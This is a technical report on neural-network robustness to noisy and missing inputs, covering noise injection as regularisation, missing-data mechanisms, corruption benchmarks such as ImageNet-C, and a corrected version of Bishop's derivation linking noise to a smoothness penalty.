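# Neural-network robustness to input noise and missing features: when noise acts as regularisation and when it does not

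## Noisy inputs, missing features and three separate claims about them

Robustness to noisy and missing inputs is the degree to which a trained neural network stays accurate when some of its input values are wrong or absent. Such inputs are common because cameras produce grainy pictures in poor light, sensors break down, and few hospital records contain every test for every patient. However, adding random noise to the inputs during training can sometimes make a network more accurate on new data, which Bishop (1995) already treated as well known in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. The usual explanation is that the noise acts as regularisation, which means anything that steers training towards simpler functions to reduce error on new data. How well this explanation applies depends on the kind of noise and on which of several different benefits it is meant to explain.

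### Training, overfitting and regularisation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, called features, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and blood sugar, or the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Its output is another number or list of numbers, such as the probability that the patient has diabetes. The network computes this output in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds the products and passes the sums through a fixed non-linear function.

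Training is the search for good weights. It needs a set of examples with known right answers, called targets, and a loss function that measures how far the outputs fall from the targets. A common choice, and the one Bishop starts from, is the sum-of-squares error

$$E = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{q=1}^{n} \lVert y(x_q) - t_q \rVert^2$$

where $x_q$ is the input of example $q$, $y(x_q)$ the network's output for it, $t_q$ the target and $n$ the number of examples. If the target is 1, an output of 0.7 gives a squared difference of 0.09 and an output of 0.2 gives 0.64. The training algorithm goes through the examples many times and changes the weights by small steps in directions that lower $E$.

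Researchers train a network to a low loss on its training examples so that it will generalise, which means doing well on new examples. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) uses the standard terms "empirical risk" for the average loss on the examples in hand and "true risk" for the expected loss over the whole distribution they came from. Nobody can compute the true risk directly, so researchers hold back some examples as a test set and measure the error there.

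Overfitting is the main way for a flexible network to fail at this. Suppose a training set contains one patient whose doctor wrote down the wrong diagnosis. A flexible enough function can bend to reproduce the mistake, which lowers the training loss and produces wrong answers for similar patients later. A function that is too rigid has the opposite trouble and misses real structure in the data. Regularisation keeps the flexible network but discourages needlessly complicated functions, most directly by adding a penalty to the loss:

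$$\tilde{E} = E + \lambda\,\Omega(y)$$

Here the penalty $\Omega$ is large for functions one wants to avoid, such as those that curve sharply, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the fit. The learned function still overfits if $\lambda$ is too small and is too simple for the task if $\lambda$ is too large.

Training with input noise changes the data but not the loss formula. Each time an example is used, the training program adds a new random vector to its input and keeps the target the same. Bishop gives the intuition that the noise will "smear out" each data point, making it difficult for the network to fit individual points precisely. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs*, explain that the network cannot simply memorise the training set because exactly the same input never comes up twice. They add that blurring helps because many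 of the functions people care about are smooth, meaning that similar inputs have similar right answers. Where the right answer jumps at a threshold, the noise blurs a real boundary. Bishop shows mathematically that small noise acts like a penalty on how sharply the output changes with the input.

Below, a "clean-trained" network is one trained on unaltered inputs, and a "noise-trained" network is one trained with new noise added each time an input is presented.

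### Noise and masking on one row of numbers

The table shows five measurements for an example patient, in their original form and after several kinds of damage and repair. Each measurement is on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible value and 1 is the highest.

| | Age | Blood pressure | Blood sugar | Cholesterol | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
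| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Impulse noise, two values hit | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Mask (1 observed, 0 missing) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero imputation | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Average in the training data | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean imputation | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Gaussian noise adds to each value a separate random number drawn from a bell curve with mean zero. The curve's standard deviation is the noise level σ, which Bishop writes as η. In the table, the five draws were +0.06, −0.13, +0.02, −0.05 and +0.11. Every value changes, most of them only a little. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) write in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that this kind of noise can appear in images in low light. Pixel values must stay within a fixed range, so image experiments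 usually clip the result, and a noisy value of 1.03 becomes 1.

Impulse noise, also known as salt-and-pepper noise, replaces some values and leaves most untouched. *ConwayNet* (2026), a paper on an image-recognition network, gives the usual recipe, in which $c$ is the replacement probability and each value becomes 0 with probability $c/2$, becomes 1 with probability $c/2$, and otherwise stays the same. At $c = 0.4$, this replaces two values in five on average. Bit errors in digital equipment are one cause of impulse noise. A replaced value contains no information about the original, whereas a value with a little Gaussian noise is still a fair estimate of it.

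Gaussian noise without clipping averages out over many draws, whereas impulse noise shifts every value except 0.5 towards 0.5 on average. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) derives the average change for a value $x$ as $c\,(\tfrac{1}{2} - x)$. At $c = 0.4$, the blood pressure of 0.90 therefore drops by 0.16 on average and the age of 0.20 rises by 0.12.

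Masking removes feature values. The mask is a list of zeros and ones that records which features of an example are present. This report uses the convention of Ayme, Boyer and colleagues (2023) in *Naive imputation implicitly regularizes high-dimensional linear models*, where 1 means observed and 0 means missing. Wiemann and colleagues also use a mask, but their 1 marks a pixel that the noise has replaced. The observed rate ρ is the probability that a feature is present, and 1 − ρ is the missingness rate.

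An ordinary network needs a number for every feature, so missing values have to be filled in, which is called imputation. Zero imputation replaces each missing value with zero, which is the same as multiplying each feature by its entry in the mask. Mean imputation uses the feature's average over the training data; the textbook section *Ad-hoc solutions* introduces it as a "quick fix". The two methods give different rows in the table, but they are equivalent once the features are centred by subtracting each feature's average. The centred version of the example row is −0.30, 0.30, 0.10, 0.20, −0.10. Zero imputation turns it into −0.30, 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0, and adding the averages back gives the mean-imputed row.

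A zero-filled row can look just like a row with impulse noise, as the blood-pressure column shows. But we know which values are missing from a record, whereas nothing marks the values that impulse noise has replaced. Zero imputation loses this information unless the network also receives the mask, which marks the missing values, as extra inputs. Without the mask, a blood pressure of 0.00 could be a very low reading or a missing one.

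### Why a value is missing

Two data sets with the same number of missing values can pose different problems if the values are missing for different reasons. The standard classification of these reasons goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), and the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* describes its current form.

Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the chance of a gap does not depend on the data, as when a laboratory drops a tube of blood and loses the patient's results. Ayme and colleagues define MCAR as the mask being statistically independent of the features and the target together. They also define a stricter version in which every entry goes missing independently of the others and with the same probability. An experimenter who deletes entries with a random number generator usually produces this stricter version. The gaps from a dropped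 tube are MCAR but don't meet the stricter definition, because every test on that tube is lost at once.

Values are missing at random (MAR) when the chance of a gap depends only on information the record contains. Suppose a clinic records every patient's age and orders a cholesterol test for everyone over 40 and a random selection of younger patients. The gaps are then concentrated among younger patients, but among patients of the same age, a gap carries no information about what the cholesterol would have been. The name is unfortunate because gaps that depend on age are not random in the everyday sense. In *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) complain that even statisticians have used the term inconsistently.

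Values are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance of a gap depends on something not in the record, often the missing value itself. For example, if a blood-sugar meter shows an error message whenever the sugar is above its measuring range, the highest readings are never recorded and the average of the rest is too low. The data alone generally cannot show whether gaps are MAR or MNAR, because telling them apart would require the missing values.

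Rubin studied inference about the parameters of a statistical model, and when a statistician may ignore the process that caused the gaps. In prediction, by contrast, a network may have to give an answer for a new patient whose record also has gaps, and its weights need not be good estimates of anything as long as the answer is good. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) observes that the three categories had seldom been discussed for prediction, where there is also a target to take into account.

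### Three claims that often travel together

Reed and Marks write that small amounts of input noise during training often result in "better generalization and fault tolerance". The textbook section *Dropout* likewise credits Bishop with connecting the demand that a function be smooth, and so simple, to the demand that it withstand disturbances of its input. Sentences of this kind are not wrong, but they bundle together claims that need separate evidence:

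- Tolerance: a clean-trained network keeps most of its accuracy when its inputs are corrupted.
- Clean gain: training with noise lowers the error on clean inputs.
- Corruption gain: training with noise lowers the error on corrupted inputs.

The three claims compare four error rates, which come from training two copies of a network, one on clean inputs and one with noise, and testing both on clean and corrupted inputs. Tolerance compares the clean-trained copy's error on clean inputs with its error on corrupted inputs. Clean gain compares the two copies on clean inputs, and corruption gain compares them on corrupted inputs. The percentages below are invented, and each row makes exactly one claim true.

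| Claim that holds | Clean-trained, clean test | Clean-trained, corrupted test | Noise-trained, clean test | Noise-trained, corrupted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance only | 10% | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Clean gain only | 10% | 40% | 8% | 42% |
| Corruption gain only | 10% | 40% | 12% | 18% |

Apart from the arithmetic, there are practical reasons to expect that one claim can hold without the others. Tolerance is a property of a network trained without noise. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, study only this property. They fix a trained network and add Gaussian noise to the test inputs, which they expressly contrast with adding noise during training. Such an experiment cannot show that noise regularises. The tolerance may come from redundancy in the data, for example when several features carry nearly the same information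 and an error in one matters little. If anything, training with noise has less room to improve a network that is already very tolerant.

Clean gain is the claim that most directly concerns regularisation. It is possible only if the clean-trained copy would have benefited from a simpler function, usually because it was overfitting. Corruption gain does not depend on this. A noise-trained network may do better on noisy tests simply because the test inputs now resemble its training inputs, and it may do worse on clean ones as a result. Wiemann and colleagues make the same distinction, calling gains on corrupted inputs unsurprising but saying that a gain on clean inputs "deserves further investigation". For a similar reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training on the corruptions in their benchmark, which is meant to measure how networks cope with unfamiliar damage. A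 useful experiment therefore reports both kinds of test. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), a study of convolutional networks (a standard design for images), plots accuracy on a clean test set and on a fully noisy one in separate panels.

Whether a network "tolerates" noise depends on the measure used. Corruption error is the error on test inputs altered by a fixed set of corruptions such as noise, blur and weather. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's errors over five severities of each corruption, divide by the total for AlexNet, an older image network, and average over 15 corruptions to get the mean corruption error, or mCE. They report the drop from clean performance separately, because the two measures can rank networks differently. For example, a network whose error rises from 10% to 30% under noise declines far more than one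 whose error rises from 40% to 42%, but it still makes fewer mistakes on the noisy inputs.

Other studies measure stability, meaning how much the output changes when the input does. Levene and Harris include one such measure, the average squared difference between the outputs for the original and the noisy input. This measure does not use the targets, so a useless network that gives every patient the same answer gets a perfect score.

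All of these measures average over random changes. A worst-case perturbation is the change of a given size that harms the prediction most, and an attacker who knows the network can search for it. A network may do well on thousands of random changes and still fail on the worst-case one.

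## How well networks trained on clean data tolerate noisy inputs

The claim that neural networks tolerate imperfect inputs goes back at least to the 1980s, when it was one of the attractions of connectionism, which explained perception and memory by the joint activity of many simple, connected units. *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, 1986) starts from the observation that people are far better than computers at perceiving objects in natural scenes and retrieving the right information from memory. Connectionists hoped that their networks would share the brain's "graceful degradation", in which performance declines gradually as damage increases or the input gets worse, whereas a single wrong symbol can make a conventional computer program fail completely.

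Karl Lashley reported in 1929 that rats lost their maze skills gradually as he removed more of their cortex. Small simulated memories behaved in a similar way. They store each item across many connections, which also help store other items. Deleting a few connections therefore makes recall of every item slightly worse but erases none of them, and an incomplete or partly wrong cue can still retrieve the whole item.

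Those simulations support a claim about tolerance of damage, which is narrower than tolerance of noisy inputs, although supporters and critics of connectionism often treated the two together. Cutting all the connections from one input has exactly the same effect as setting that input to zero, so this damage is equivalent to a missing feature. Gaussian noise is a different test because it changes every input at once. In both cases, the network adds up many contributions, and an error in one of them may matter little to the total.

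### Averaging over redundant features

Suppose that 100 features all carry the same signal $z$, each with its own error:

$$x_i = z + \varepsilon_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 100$$

The errors are independent of one another, and each has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A model that reads only the first feature outputs $z + \varepsilon_1$, so its output noise has variance $\sigma^2$. A second model averages all 100 features. The variances of independent errors add up, which gives $100\sigma^2$ for the sum, and dividing the sum by 100 divides its variance by $100^2$:

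$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\varepsilon_i\right) = \frac{100\,\sigma^2}{100^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{100}$$

The standard deviation of the output noise therefore falls from σ to σ/10.

In a classifier, this can make the difference between frequent mistakes and almost none, even though the two models give identical answers on clean inputs. Suppose the right answer is "yes" whenever the signal is above 0.5, the signal is 0.7 and σ is 0.5. A model then gives the wrong answer only if noise lowers its output by more than 0.2. For the model with one feature, that is 0.4 standard deviations, which happens about 34% of the time. For the averaging model, it is 4 standard deviations, which happens about three times in 100,000.

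### When the errors do not cancel

The calculation depends on two assumptions, that the errors are independent and that the model spreads its weight evenly. Suppose first that the errors partly share a cause, as when several sensors run off one unstable power supply. If every pair of errors has correlation $r$, the average of $n$ features has output noise

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

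With $r = 0.2$ and 100 features, the variance is $0.208\,\sigma^2$, about 21 times what it would be with independent errors. Adding more features barely reduces it, because it cannot fall below $0.2\,\sigma^2$.

Uneven weights also make a model more sensitive to noise. If a model multiplies each feature by a weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1, its output noise has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2$. When one feature has a weight of 0.9 and the other 99 share the remaining 0.1, the variance is about $0.81\,\sigma^2$, so the model is nearly as sensitive as one that uses a single feature, even though it uses all 100.

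| Model and noise | Variance of output noise | Wrong answers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | σ² | 34% |
| Average of 100, independent errors | 0.01σ² | 0.003% |
| Average of 100, correlation 0.2 | 0.208σ² | 19% |
| Weight of 0.9 on one feature, independent errors | 0.81σ² | 33% |

Averaging also does not remove bias, such as the shift towards 0.5 that impulse noise causes. With more readings, the average converges on the wrong value.

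A network can tolerate a lot of random noise and still be easy to attack, because random changes to many features mostly cancel out, while a worst-case perturbation makes them add up. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each of 100 features typically has a total length (the square root of the summed squared changes) of about 10σ and moves the features' average by about σ/10. An attacker limited to the same total length can raise every feature by σ, which moves the average by σ. The attacker's advantage over random noise is the square root of the number of features, so for an average over 150,000 pixel values it would be nearly 400-fold.

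Redundant features make tolerance possible, but clean training does not guarantee that a network will use them evenly. In the example without noise, all 100 features are identical and every set of weights that adds up to 1 has the same training loss, so the weights the model learns depend on the training algorithm. A linear model that starts with all its weights at zero changes them by equal steps and ends up with the plain average. If some features have larger values than others, their weights grow faster and the model relies on them more. The clean loss does not correct for this, so the noise tolerance of a real network has to be measured.

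### How the corruption benchmarks work

The standard measurements for images use ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Its 15 corruptions fall into four groups:

| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
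| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Shot noise is the graininess caused by light arriving in separate particles. Applying all 75 combinations of corruption and severity to the 50,000 validation images gives a benchmark of 3.75 million images (*Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition*, 2019). Some corruptions also vary between images at the same severity, so each foggy picture, for example, has its own fog. CIFAR-100-C applies the same 15 corruptions and five severities to CIFAR-100, a collection of much smaller pictures in 100 categories.

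Only three of the benchmark's 15 corruptions are noise of the kind the averaging calculation assumes, with independent errors in each pixel. Fog and blur change neighbouring pixels together, so their errors are far from independent. A single score for the whole benchmark therefore combines tolerance of noise with tolerance of other kinds of damage.

In symbols, with $E_{s,c}$ for a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error $\mathrm{CE}_c$ and its average, the mCE, are:

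$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

Dividing by AlexNet's error roughly adjusts for how hard each corruption is, since fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does. An mCE of 80% therefore means that the network makes, on average over the corruptions, 80% as many mistakes as AlexNet, not that its error rate is 80%. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both mCE and the plain average of the error rates, which is easier to compare with clean error.

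In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, had an error of 23.9% on clean images against AlexNet's 43.5%, so it made 55% as many mistakes. Its mCE, which averages its error relative to AlexNet's across the types of corruption, was 76.7%, so it lost much of its advantage once the images were corrupted. The loss was small for brightness, where its corruption error was 57%, and larger for the three kinds of noise, where it was between 80% and 83%.

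To measure how much corruption increases a network's error, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract its clean error from its corrupted error, then divide by the same difference for AlexNet. They call the average across corruptions the relative mCE. Suppose a network's error rises from 24% on clean images to 60% under some corruption, while AlexNet's rises from 43.5% to 80%. The network's ordinary corruption error is 60 divided by 80, or 75%, a clear improvement on AlexNet. Its relative corruption error is 36 divided by 36.5, or about 99%, because both networks got worse by nearly the same amount. Among the real networks, accuracy on corrupted images improved greatly from AlexNet to ResNet, but mostly because the newer networks were more accurate on clean images.

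Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested much smaller changes with a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P. For noise, they made a sequence of copies of a clean image, each with minute random changes, and counted how often the network's prediction for a copy differed from its prediction for the original. They found "surprising instability" in the networks of the time. This count measures stability rather than accuracy, and the two benchmarks sometimes ranked the networks' robustness differently.

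### Recent results for clean-trained networks

Wiemann and colleagues published newer measurements in July 2026. They were mainly studying a way of training with noise, but needed clean-trained networks for comparison. They trained a WideResNet, a convolutional network with unusually wide layers, from scratch on CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, they started from existing weights and continued training a ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and learns how much each one should count. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

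The paper calls its figures mCE, but they are plain averages of error rates, without the usual division by AlexNet's error rates. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the paper's results.

| Network and data | Clean error | Average error on corrupted images | Average error on the three noise types | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 25.7% | 52.6% | 74.6% | 64% |
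| ResNet50, ImageNet | 25.8% | 89.1% | 93.0% | 15% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 20.1% | 69.5% | 78.5% | 38% |

None of these networks keeps most of its accuracy under the benchmark's noise, but they do keep some. Random guessing among 100 categories would give an error of 99%, so the WideResNet still gets a good deal of information from a noisy picture.

Noise was harder for all three networks than the other corruptions were on average. The WideResNet's average error was nearly 75% on noise, compared with 47.1% on the 12 other corruptions. The averaging calculation might lead one to expect the opposite, because averaging over neighbouring pixels reduces noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. Part of the difference may come from the benchmark's settings, since there is no common scale for matching an amount of noise to an amount of fog. But the results do not support the idea that clean training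 reliably produces networks that average such noise away.

The ViT's error rose most sharply between clean images and the mildest severity, from 20.1% to 57.1%, and then in smaller steps to 82.1% at the harshest. Because the severity levels are not evenly spaced, these figures provide little evidence about noise weaker than severity 1. A network could be quite stable under such noise and still lose much of its accuracy by severity 1.

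The ViT did better than the ResNet50 on all 15 corruptions. Wiemann and colleagues' saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the output, suggest a possible reason for the ResNet50's weakness. Before any training with noise, the ResNet50 concentrated on a few pixels in both clean and noisy images. This looks like the model that puts nearly all its weight on one feature. The ViT had a different weakness. In a picture with artificial snow, it focused on faint patterns in the snow and largely missed the main object. The maps don't establish what caused these failures, because they cover only a few example images and the two networks also differed in their optimisation method and in how long the additional training lasted.

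The ResNet50 result needs some caution because its error is much higher than the original benchmark implies. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% there, and since AlexNet's error cannot exceed 100%, ResNet-50's plain average error must have been 76.7% or less. Wiemann and colleagues report 89.1% for the same design with a similar clean error. The gap also appears for changes in brightness, where they report an error of 79.1% and the original result implies at most 57%. They do not explain the difference, but *CEB Improves Model Robustness* notes that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, which may account for some of it. Comparing the ResNet50 with the ViT within Wiemann and colleagues' study is safer than comparing either with figures from elsewhere.

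### Comparisons with people

Testing people on the same noisy images helps to show whether a network's high error comes from a weakness in the network or from noise that has destroyed the information needed to recognise the object. If people can still name the object, the information is there and the network has failed to use it.

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe two 2017 comparisons of people and neural networks. Dodge and Karam found that people were more robust than convolutional networks to Gaussian noise and blur, even after the networks had extra training on those distortions. Geirhos and colleagues found that people and networks made different kinds of mistakes on noisy and elastically distorted images. In the same year, Hosseini and colleagues used impulse noise to make Google's commercial image-recognition service fail, which showed that the problem extended beyond research models.

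These results show that a network can perform well on the task it was trained for and still miss information that remains visible in a noisy picture. They concern the convolutional networks of 2017, so we can't infer from them whether current systems still fall short of people, or by how much.

### When the output is a quantity

Classification can exaggerate the effect of a small disturbance, because the answer changes completely when the output crosses a boundary. A network that predicts a quantity, such as river flow, has no such boundary. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026) tests river-flow models in 1,347 German catchments by making small changes to the weather data, designed to increase the models' error. It uses the fast gradient sign method, a quick approximation to the worst-case perturbation, which calculates whether raising or lowering each input value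 would increase the error and then moves every value by a small amount in that direction.

Targeted changes to the inputs are harder to withstand than random ones. In this study they made the predictions worse, as the researchers expected, but catastrophic failures were rare. The predicted flow often changed roughly in proportion to the perturbation, at least for small perturbations. The study also compared LSTMs, which are neural networks for sequences, with HBV models, which have physical knowledge built in as equations for processes such as snowmelt and water storage in the soil. The LSTMs were generally more robust. The result does not carry over to image classifiers, which have far more inputs and whose outputs can switch from one class to another.

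### Where the noise enters

All the measurements so far describe noise by its type and size, but a 2026 study of soil moisture by Singh, Singh and Gaurav in *Geophysical Research Letters* suggests that its timing can matter just as much. According to *AI Models Falter When Soil Moisture Changes Matter Most* (Critical Zone News, 2026), the researchers used hourly records from 21 measuring stations in five countries to train a Fourier neural operator, a type of network for learning how physical quantities vary together. Its task was to predict moisture deeper in the soil from the readings of a sensor 5 centimetres down.

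Most hours in such a record are uneventful, but a few are highly informative, such as the hour when rain reaches dry ground. The team had earlier found that a network could learn from far fewer examples if those examples included these critical moments. In the new study they put errors either into critical moments or into an equal number of ordinary ones, retrained the network each time, and tested it on records it had not seen.

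The study put errors in the training inputs, so it does not test how well a clean-trained network tolerates noise. It does clearly show that the size of the noise is not enough to predict the harm. Systematic bias, meaning errors in the same direction, did the most damage. At the highest level tested, bias in the critical moments raised the prediction error for the shallowest target by a median of 127.7%, while the same disturbance in ordinary moments raised it by 7.4%.

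Smaller errors showed the same pattern. When the disturbance was 10% of the input scale used in the experiment, 64.3% of the networks with errors in critical moments became less accurate than a reference network trained on 70% of the full record, compared with 13.5% of those with errors in ordinary moments. The bias result fits the averaging calculation, since errors in the same direction cannot cancel. The difference between critical and ordinary moments is an additional effect. It resembles the case of uneven weights, in that an error does more harm where the model has more to learn from the reading. The researchers tested only one family of models, so it is unclear whether the effect would be as large in others.

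Sensitivity to noise can also differ between the outputs of a single model. In *Diffusion-Based Physics-Aware Modeling of Subsurface Soil Moisture* (2026), the same three researchers added several kinds of noise to the surface readings of another soil-moisture model, including noise in which successive errors were similar. Predictions for a depth of 20 centimetres worsened most, while those for deeper layers worsened less. One possible reason is that moisture far below the surface is less closely related to the latest surface reading, so the model gives that reading less weight. If so, the deeper predictions are stable partly because the noisy input is less informative about them, which differs from tolerance gained by averaging over many useful features.

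## Why small input noise acts like a smoothness penalty

On clean training inputs, a model that relies on one of 100 identical features has the same loss as a model that averages all 100. Adding noise to the training inputs raises the first model's loss much more than the second's. For a linear model, the average increase exactly equals a standard regularisation penalty. For a neural network, a similar result holds approximately when the noise is small, but there is also a second term that can raise or lower the loss.

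### The linear model

The output of a linear model is a weighted sum of the features, $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Suppose the training program adds to each feature an independent random number $\xi_i$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The output becomes $w \cdot x + w \cdot \xi$, and the squared error for a target $t$ is

$$(w \cdot x + w \cdot \xi - t)^2 = (w \cdot x - t)^2 + 2\,(w \cdot x - t)(w \cdot \xi) + (w \cdot \xi)^2$$

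The middle term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. In the last term, products of the noise on two different features also average to zero, which leaves $\sigma^2 w_i^2$ for each feature. The average over the noise is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[(w \cdot (x + \xi) - t)^2\right] = (w \cdot x - t)^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Minimising a squared error plus a multiple of the squared weights is ridge regression, one of the oldest forms of regularisation. As Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) note in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, the correspondence is exact for linear regression. The noise can be large, and it does not have to be Gaussian.

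A model with one weight and one training example illustrates the identity. The example has $x = 1$ and $t = 2$, and the noise is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, so $\sigma^2 = 0.25$.

| Weight | Clean output | Noisy outputs | Clean squared error | σ²w² | Average noisy squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 or 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 or 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
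| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 or 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

A weight of 2 fits the clean example perfectly, but a weight of 1.6 gives the lowest average error on the noisy one. Training with this noise therefore shrinks the weight by a fifth. On new data, that helps only if the clean-trained weight was too large.

With the 100 identical features, a weight of 1 on a single feature adds $\sigma^2$ to the loss, whereas weights of 0.01 on all of them add $100 \times 0.01^2\,\sigma^2 = 0.01\sigma^2$. These are the output-noise variances from the averaging calculation, now included in the training loss. The loss is therefore lowest only when the weights are equal, wherever training starts.

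*On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) extends the ridge result to random feature models, which are simple networks whose first layer has fixed random weights. Training adjusts only the weights that combine that layer's outputs. For Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise, the paper shows that the noise amounts to a weighted ridge penalty in the limit of large problems.

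### Taylor expansion for a curved function

In an ordinary neural network, the effect of noise varies from one input to another, because the output changes steeply in some places and hardly at all in others. Bishop handles this with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point from its slope and curvature there. For a network with one input, first derivative $y'$ and second derivative $y''$,

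$$y(x + \xi) \approx y + \xi\,y' + \tfrac{1}{2}\xi^2 y''$$

Subtracting the target, squaring, and keeping terms up to $\xi^2$ gives

$$(y - t)^2 + 2\xi\,(y - t)\,y' + \xi^2\left[\,y'^2 + (y - t)\,y''\,\right]$$

The factor ½ in front of $y''$ has gone because squaring the sum doubles the product of $y - t$ with each of the other terms. The term in $\xi$ averages to zero and $\xi^2$ averages to $\sigma^2$, so the average noisy error is approximately

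$$(y - t)^2 + \sigma^2\left[\,y'^2 + (y - t)\,y''\,\right]$$

For several inputs and outputs, the bracket becomes a sum over every input $i$ and output $k$. Terms that mix two inputs vanish because the noise on one is uncorrelated with the noise on the other:

$$\sigma^2 \sum_k \sum_i \left[\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + (y_k - t_k)\,\frac{\partial^2 y_k}{\partial x_i^2}\right]$$

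The squared first derivatives form the Jacobian penalty, named after the Jacobian, the table of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The penalty is never negative, and it is zero only where the output is flat. In a linear model, each first derivative is a weight and every second derivative is zero, which gives the ridge penalty again.

The first part arises because noise spreads the output around its average with a variance of about $\sigma^2 y'^2$, which always raises the squared error. The second part, the curvature term, arises because noise also shifts the average by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 y''$. On an upward-bending curve, the shift is upward because a step to one side raises the output more than an equal step to the other side lowers it. An upward shift increases the error if the network's output is already above the target and reduces it if the output is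 below.

Bishop's paper gives the curvature term half this weight, which a direct calculation shows is wrong. Let $y = x^2$, $x = 1$ and $t = 0$, so the squared error without noise is 1. With Gaussian noise, the average error is that of $(1 + \xi)^4$, which is exactly $1 + 6\sigma^2 + 3\sigma^4$. The formula above gives an increase of $\sigma^2(4 + 2) = 6\sigma^2$, which is correct except for the $\sigma^4$ term, while the half weight gives $5\sigma^2$. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the exact average is 1.0603, the correct formula gives 1.06 and the misprinted one gives 1.05.

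The slip does not affect Bishop's main conclusion, because he later drops the curvature term, but it would matter in a training program that kept the term. Bishop gives the term the right weight in a technical report from the same year, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) also give it the right weight in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, but the half weight reappears in a derivation by Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) in *Staying on the Manifold*.

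Rifai and colleagues reach the result by a shorter route, expanding the whole loss instead of the network's output. Gaussian noise replaces the loss for one example at a given input with an average over nearby inputs. For small noise, this changes the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$ times the sum of its second derivatives with respect to the input. The same mathematics describes heat spreading through a solid, where hot spots cool and cold spots warm. A 1997 paper, *Noise Injection*, uses this connection to study where the Taylor approximation is valid, since the heat-flow description holds for Gaussian noise of any size.

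### Bishop's argument for dropping the curvature term

The curvature term can reward a function for being rough, which a useful penalty should never do. If the output is 0.5 above the target and the second derivative is −100, the term lowers the approximate loss by $50\sigma^2$, and an even sharper bend would lower it further. Rifai and colleagues warn that the term may encourage very high curvature if a network's predictions are too high or too low on average. The true average of a squared error can't be negative, so the approximate loss lacks a lower limit only because the expansion is truncated. Bishop concludes that the two-term formula is unsuitable for a training algorithm. It would also require a lot of computation, because computing its gradient with respect to the weights means differentiating second derivatives.

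His way out starts from the fact that examples with the same input can have different targets. Suppose that 30% of the patients with a certain set of measurements have diabetes. Their targets are 1, and those of the other 70% are 0. The output with the lowest average squared error for this group is 0.3, the average target. Bishop writes this average as $\langle t \mid x \rangle$ and splits the clean error into two parts:

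$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(y(x) - \langle t \mid x \rangle)^2\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(t \mid x)\right]$$

The network can affect only the first part, which is zero when its output for each input equals the average target for that input. The second part is the unavoidable error from patients with the same measurements but different diagnoses.

At this best output, the prediction error is −0.7 for 30% of the group and +0.3 for the rest, which averages to zero. All these patients have the same input, so the network's second derivative is the same for all of them, and their curvature terms cancel even if the individual errors are large.

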